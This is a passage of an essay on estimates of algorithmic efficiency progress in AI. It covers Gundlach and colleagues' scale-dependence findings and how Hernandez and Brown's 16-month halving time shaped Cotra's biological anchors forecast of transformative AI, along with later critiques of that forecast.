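*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines which inventions could explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 language study implies for 2012 to 2023. The researchers removed one improvement at a time from small models and compared efficiency at the same quality of text prediction. Most improvements raised efficiency less than twofold. All of them together, including the switch to the Transformer, raised it 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

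The rest of the answer seems to lie in scale. They trained a series of Transformers and a series of LSTMs, the standard design for text before 2017, at increasing sizes. At a modest level of performance the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. At a better level, which took both designs more compute to reach, it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolated to the budgets of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers is worth 352-fold. A later correction to the balance between model size and data, known as Chinchilla scaling, adds 3.7-fold, and its value also depends on scale. Everything else adds 2.6-fold:

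352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

That is a gain of about 2.1-fold a year. Measured logarithmically, 88 per cent of the gain comes from the two changes whose value depends on scale.

The paper extrapolates far beyond its experiments, in which the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. Compute budgets in 2023 were more than 10,000 times larger than any it tested. An earlier version put the total at 6,930-fold, twice the present figure. I therefore trust the qualitative finding, that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, more than the figure of 352.

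In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach (2026) later made a separate estimate that avoids extrapolation. It uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of predictive performance as fast as possible, with the data and approximate model size fixed. The contest began in 2024 from a reproduction of a 2019 design, and Gundlach spreads the roughly 30-fold gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, or 1.6-fold a year. Some of the winning tricks probably don't work on larger models.

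The table gives all these estimates as yearly multiples.

| Estimate | What is held fixed | Saving per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy; ImageNet data | 1.7 | not given |
| Epoch AI (Erdil and Besiroglu) | Performance on ImageNet | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 (95%) |
| Epoch AI (2024 language study) | Quality of text prediction | 2.8 | 1.5 to 64 (95%, revised) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, *Origin* | Quality of text prediction, relative to LSTMs | 2.1 | not given |
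| Gundlach | Quality of text prediction, data, model size | 1.6 | not given |
| Patel and Han | Score on ten easy benchmarks | 1.6 | 1.5 to 1.7 (one standard deviation) |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro score | about 3.5 | not given |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined capability score | 6 | 1 to 50 (across model families) |
| Scher | Score on a benchmark index | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 (80%, overall guess) |
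| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | Capability, all training included | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, *Price* | Benchmark score; price of use, not training | about 3 | 1.4 to 7.9 (90%) |

The lowest figures come from small networks trained under controlled conditions. The highest come from comparing released models on benchmarks, so they also include gains from better data, distillation and the training that follows learning to predict text. Hernandez and Brown's figure of 1.7 belongs with the controlled experiments and is close to what Gundlach found for small language models. It is probably much too low as an estimate of how quickly the compute needed to match last year's chatbot falls.

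The rate at which algorithms become more efficient matters for proposals to govern AI, some of which would monitor training runs above a set amount of compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on such controls, quotes estimates of efficiency gains from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The compute needed for a given dangerous capability would fall tenfold in about two years at the lowest estimate and in less than seven months at the highest.

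### Multiplying by a single factor

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. If a better algorithm saves a larger proportion of compute in larger runs, a gain measured at one scale is wrong at another. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that progress in language models since 2012 has increased efficiency perhaps 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with 3,360-fold at 2023 compute budgets. Hernandez and Brown measured their factor of 25 on networks that needed between about 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, and applied it to training runs of about 10²³ FLOP.

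Forecasts face a further problem because the two factors are no longer independent. Byrnes imagines developers who switch to Transformers in 2018 and then invent nothing more until 2025, while their training runs keep growing. Their methods would seem to improve every year compared with LSTMs, because larger runs gain more from the same invention. If compute stopped growing, this improvement would stop too, but a forecaster who had projected it forward and multiplied it by the growth in compute would expect it to continue.

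As with the giant DQN, the measured rate of progress depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each piece of text. Their efficiency rises 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but when the same models are measured against ordinary Transformers, it stays at twofold, a growth rate of zero.

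Defenders of effective compute can fairly reply that the definition names its baseline, the methods of 2012. If those methods scale badly, the extra compute they need should count toward the efficiency gain. On this view, the mistake is treating the efficiency factor as a constant when it should vary with compute. Gundlach and colleagues themselves keep the idea of a compute-equivalent gain and make it a function of scale. As long as compute keeps growing at its usual pace, a forecaster can still extrapolate the combined trend, because it already includes any efficiency gains that depend on scale.

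They can also question how much scale dependence explains. The main evidence for it is one set of small experiments, and none of the speedrun's improvements clearly depends on scale. Ho adds, in a survey for Epoch AI, that capabilities rose over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than inventions that need larger runs to be useful.

These replies defend the concept of effective compute better than they defend the 16-month figure. The figure matters most in scenarios where compute stops growing and all further progress must come from software. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models such a scenario, in which AI systems speed up AI research on a fixed stock of chips. He still uses effective compute, though for running AI researchers rather than training them. The rate of efficiency progress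 alone accounts for 45 per cent of his uncertainty about whether progress would keep accelerating, more than all his other inputs combined.

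## Compute and efficiency together in forecasts of transformative AI

Hernandez and Brown left forecasting to others. Within months, Ajeya Cotra took it up at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that Hernandez had once advised. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), estimated when someone could build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her main source for the rate of algorithmic progress was Hernandez and Brown's study.

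### Compute required and compute affordable

Cotra asked when a developer could first afford the compute to train a single model with transformative effects. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, the answer depends on how much compute the training requires and how much a developer can afford. The requirement starts at the amount needed with 2020 methods and falls as algorithms improve. The affordable amount is the number of operations per dollar multiplied by the dollars someone will spend on one training run. The forecast for any year is the probability that the requirement has fallen below the affordable amount.

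Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra estimated the requirement from biology, in six ways that she called anchors. The lowest is based on the computation that a human brain performs between birth and the age of 32. The highest is the computation that nervous systems have performed over the whole of evolution, which she estimated by assuming about 10²¹ ancestors at any time, each with the brain of a nematode worm. Another anchor gives the model as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The other three, which together got 65 per cent of the weight, start from a neural network about as powerful as the brain and ask how much training it would need:

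training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations per "subjective second", the time the network takes to process as much as a person processes in a second. Cotra's central estimate was 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴, and K × P^α is the number of training examples a network of this size needs, about 10¹³. H, the horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has helped. It might be one second for predicting the next word, but years for doing scientific research. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons.

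To estimate when the compute would be affordable, Cotra assumed that its price would halve every 2.5 years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double about every two years, up to 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP. These assumptions gave a probability of about 8 per cent that the compute would be affordable by 2030, 46 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. The median year was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

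OpenAI's 2018 study of compute had a smaller part in this. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, collects the passages in which Cotra justified her numbers. To reach $1 billion by 2025, spending had to double about every six months, and Cotra cited OpenAI's post as evidence that it had recently been growing at such a pace. She didn't project the 3.4-month trend any further. (Amodei, the post's co-author, was also one of two technical advisers whose discussions with Cotra led to the report, though she stressed that the conclusions were her own.)

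### How Cotra adjusted the 16 months

Cotra warned that of the four main parts of her model, algorithmic progress was the one she had "spent the least time thinking about". Besides Hernandez and Brown's paper, she knew of one systematic study, by Katja Grace in 2013, which mostly predated deep learning. She relied on a summary by Paul Christiano, her other adviser, who put the halving times at 13 to 36 months.

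Cotra then assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had measured. Image classification is a narrow task with a clear benchmark, so many researchers can work directly on improving their scores. They can't do that for a transformative model because none exists to test. Any compute savings would have to carry over from work on other problems, and a transformative model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Cotra said there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to adjust, and that some readers would want to adjust the other way. Hernandez and Brown might have agreed with those readers, since they thought their own figure was probably too low.

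She also limited how much better algorithms could ever reduce the compute required. She thought less reduction was possible for anchors that already implied a low requirement.

| Anchor | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Halving time | Ceiling on savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
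| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

A halving time of 30 months is near the middle of her range. Over ten years, or 120 months, the compute required falls by these amounts:

30 months: 2^(120 ÷ 30) = 16-fold

16 months, as Hernandez and Brown measured: 2^(120 ÷ 16) ≈ 181-fold

8 months, as Epoch AI later estimated for language models: 2^(120 ÷ 8) ≈ 33,000-fold

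The ceilings matter as much as the rates, because a 181-fold saving exceeds the ceilings for two of the anchors and a 33,000-fold saving exceeds those for every anchor except evolution.

### Where the forecast went wrong

By 2026 most people forecasting transformative AI thought a date around 2050 was much too late. Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 in 2022. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander defends most of her model and attributes the late date mainly to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She assumed that algorithms improved by about 30 per cent a year, while later data from Epoch AI gave a figure of about 200 per cent. Alexander reports that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in the forecast.

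Alexander's evidence comes from a later model by Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, who in 2023 extended Cotra's approach to include AI systems that speed up research on chips and algorithms. In both models, algorithms improve by roughly 30 per cent a year. Alexander writes that when John Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers, the predicted date for AGI moved to 2030.

In his own account, from February 2025, Crox started from 2040, the model's date for AI that can do every job in the economy. Epoch AI's growth rates for compute and algorithms moved that date only to late 2034. Crox made a second change, which he called more debatable. He judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5 per cent of AI research work, and inferred that full automation would take 5,000 times less effective compute than Davidson had assumed. That change alone moved the date to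 2032, and both together moved it to late 2028. The 2030 in Alexander's essay is Crox's average over faster and slower scenarios, all of which include the second change.

Crox has effective compute growing about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in Davidson's original. Cotra's growth rate changes in 2025, so neither 2.5-fold nor Alexander's 3.6-fold describes her forecast very well. Multiplied together, her inputs give growth of about sevenfold a year before then, while spending doubles every six months, and about 2.5-fold a year afterwards. Alexander says her spending forecast was close. But the cost of the largest training runs has been rising 3.5-fold a year, and if that continues, her slower spending growth after 2025 will be as large an error as the one on algorithms.

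### What the unadjusted figure would have changed

Cotra's 30 per cent combines a measurement with her own adjustment, and Alexander doesn't separate the two when he compares it with 200 per cent. A 16-month halving time means growth of 68 per cent a year. Using that instead of 30 per cent raises Alexander's 3.6-fold figure to about 4.7-fold, which closes roughly a quarter of the gap to 10.7 on a logarithmic scale. With Crox's multiples, it raises 2.5-fold to 3.2-fold and closes about a sixth of the gap to 12 on the same scale.

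The effect on dates is easier to see with a single anchor. Take the medium horizon, with its median requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020. Cotra expected a dollar to buy about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, so $1 billion would buy 4 × 10²⁶. After that, cheaper chips add 0.4 doublings a year and higher spending adds 0.5. The table gives the year in which the two curves cross, with her ceiling treated as a hard stop. (Her limit on spending, left out here, would delay the last column by less than a year.)

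| Halving time of compute required | No ceiling on savings | 1,000-fold ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months (Cotra) | 2042 | 2043 |
| 16 months (Hernandez and Brown) | 2039 | 2043 |
| 8 months (Epoch AI) | 2033 | 2043 |

Without a ceiling, the unadjusted figure brings the date forward by three years, and Epoch AI's rate brings it forward by nine. With the ceiling, the halving time makes no difference, because algorithms reach the limit of their savings before 2043 in every case, and the remaining time depends on progress in chips and growth in spending. In Cotra's own model the savings level off gradually, so a faster rate would bring the date forward somewhat. Alexander's remark that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations is true only if the ceilings are corrected too.

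Most of the error would therefore have remained if Cotra had used the 16-month figure unchanged. Alexander agrees. He told a reader who suspected that social pressure had shaped the forecast that the forecast would have been far too late even if she had adjusted Hernandez and Brown's figure in the other direction.

He explains the low figure by saying that matching AlexNet was an easy task, whereas advancing the state of the art is hard and leaves more room for improvement. That may be part of the reason, but Hernandez and Brown found almost the same rate with a harder accuracy target. The 200 per cent figure also measures something different, because it comes from language models whose training data improved along with their designs, and it is very uncertain. Cotra's mistake came more from having only the ImageNet result to go on than from misjudging it.

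In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in a forecasting tournament how much training efficiency on ImageNet would improve over AlexNet's, the measure Hernandez and Brown used. The superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier contests, gave answers implying that the compute needed would halve every 1.6 years until 2030. Hadshar put this rate and their other answers into Cotra's model, and the median date for transformative AI was around 2090. Lengthening the halving time to 2.7 years, to copy Cotra's adjustment, barely changed the results.

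The superforecasters' other answers explain why. They expected spending to double only every 8.4 years and the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years. They also expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, but actual training runs had already cost more than that by 2023. With spending growing so slowly, better algorithms can't make up the difference before reaching their limits.

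### Objections to the whole method

The blogger nostalgebraist noticed the weak input early. His main complaint was that Cotra's result depended on Moore's law continuing for decades, but he also noted briefly that her forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about ImageNet classifiers and on the part of the model she had thought about least. Alexander now considers the second criticism the better one, though it only questioned the forecast's reliability and gave no reason to expect faster progress. Marius Hobbhahn, who later ran the evaluation group Apollo Research, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also argued that she should have used a range for inputs like this one, because with single values the model gave too little probability to early dates.

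Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, rejected the whole approach. He didn't think the brain's computation was a good guide to how much compute an AI needs, since brains and AIs may use compute in entirely different ways. He also expected someone to find a new method that a steady rate of algorithmic progress wouldn't capture. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions the report doesn't make. Karnofsky treated the compute estimates as one input to his views on timing, not as a description of how transformative AI would be built.

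Alexander reopened the argument in his essay. He thinks progress since 2020 supports Cotra on this point, because it has come largely from more compute and no new paradigm has arrived. A critic on the forum LessWrong disagrees. Models that reason at length before answering become more capable by using more compute when they run, which Cotra didn't count, and the critic sees this as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Alexander had called the change real but too small to explain a twenty-year error.

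The LessWrong author also objects to averaging the anchors. Multiplying five rough guesses works well if each is within a factor of two, because the errors partly cancel and the product is typically off by a factor of four or five. It fails if one guess has no connection to reality, and the critic takes the anchor based mostly on nematodes as a sign that the others are no better. Alexander had already answered that using only the middle anchor leaves the date almost unchanged. This addresses the objection to averaging but gives no independent support for the middle anchor.

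A plausible date from a model is also weak evidence for it if someone has corrected the inputs after everyone knows which date is plausible. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, offers better evidence because he recalls correcting the inputs early. Soon after Cotra's spreadsheet came out, he says, he changed each input to what he thought correct and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, people must start from an intuition and choose the inputs afterwards. Kokotajlo remembers the model changing his intuitions, though he grants that intuition still plays a central part.

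### Other forecasts that multiply the two

Some forecasters used Hernandez's figures more directly than Cotra did. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, an online essay written after GPT-3 appeared, takes the 3.4-month doubling time from OpenAI's 2018 post and applies the 16-month halving time to machine learning in general. At that rate, efficiency would improve about 160-fold by the end of the decade, which the essay widens to a range of 100-fold to 1,000-fold. The author later added a note expressing less confidence about algorithmic progress. The essay also places GPT-3 on the 2018 trend line, although the model was well below it.

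Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* handles the problem much as Cotra did. It starts from the rate of progress in computer vision and multiplies it by a factor for how much faster or slower progress toward transformative models might be. Epoch AI estimated that factor by polling its staff. Cotra used a single value, but Epoch AI used a distribution, which partly addresses Hobbhahn's criticism.

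In his 2023 interview with Clearer Thinking, Hernandez made a similar argument. His three exponential trends, in spending, chip prices and algorithms, are the same three that make Cotra's curves converge. But he didn't estimate how much compute transformative AI would need, as Cotra did with her anchors.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this reasoning in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing roughly threefold a year (about half an order of magnitude), so that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. He compared the expected gain by 2027 with the gain between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and concluded that AGI by 2027 was plausible. He based this on his judgement of how much more capable another jump of that size would make the models, rather than on a biological estimate of the compute required. He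 combined the two trends as Hernandez and Brown did, but took his efficiency rates from Epoch AI.

The link to AI 2027, which Alexander helped to write, is looser still. Its forecasters relied mainly on the trend in the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and on projections of compute. Kokotajlo says he builds on Cotra's work, but according to the LessWrong reply he replaced her biological estimates with his own. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could build a sound forecast on her report. The AI 2027 group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) includes a history of such forecasts. In that history, Cotra converts algorithmic progress into an equivalent increase in training compute to get "effective compute", and Davidson and Epoch AI then build on her method. Hernandez and Brown had already defined effective compute that way in the paper Cotra used for her halving times.
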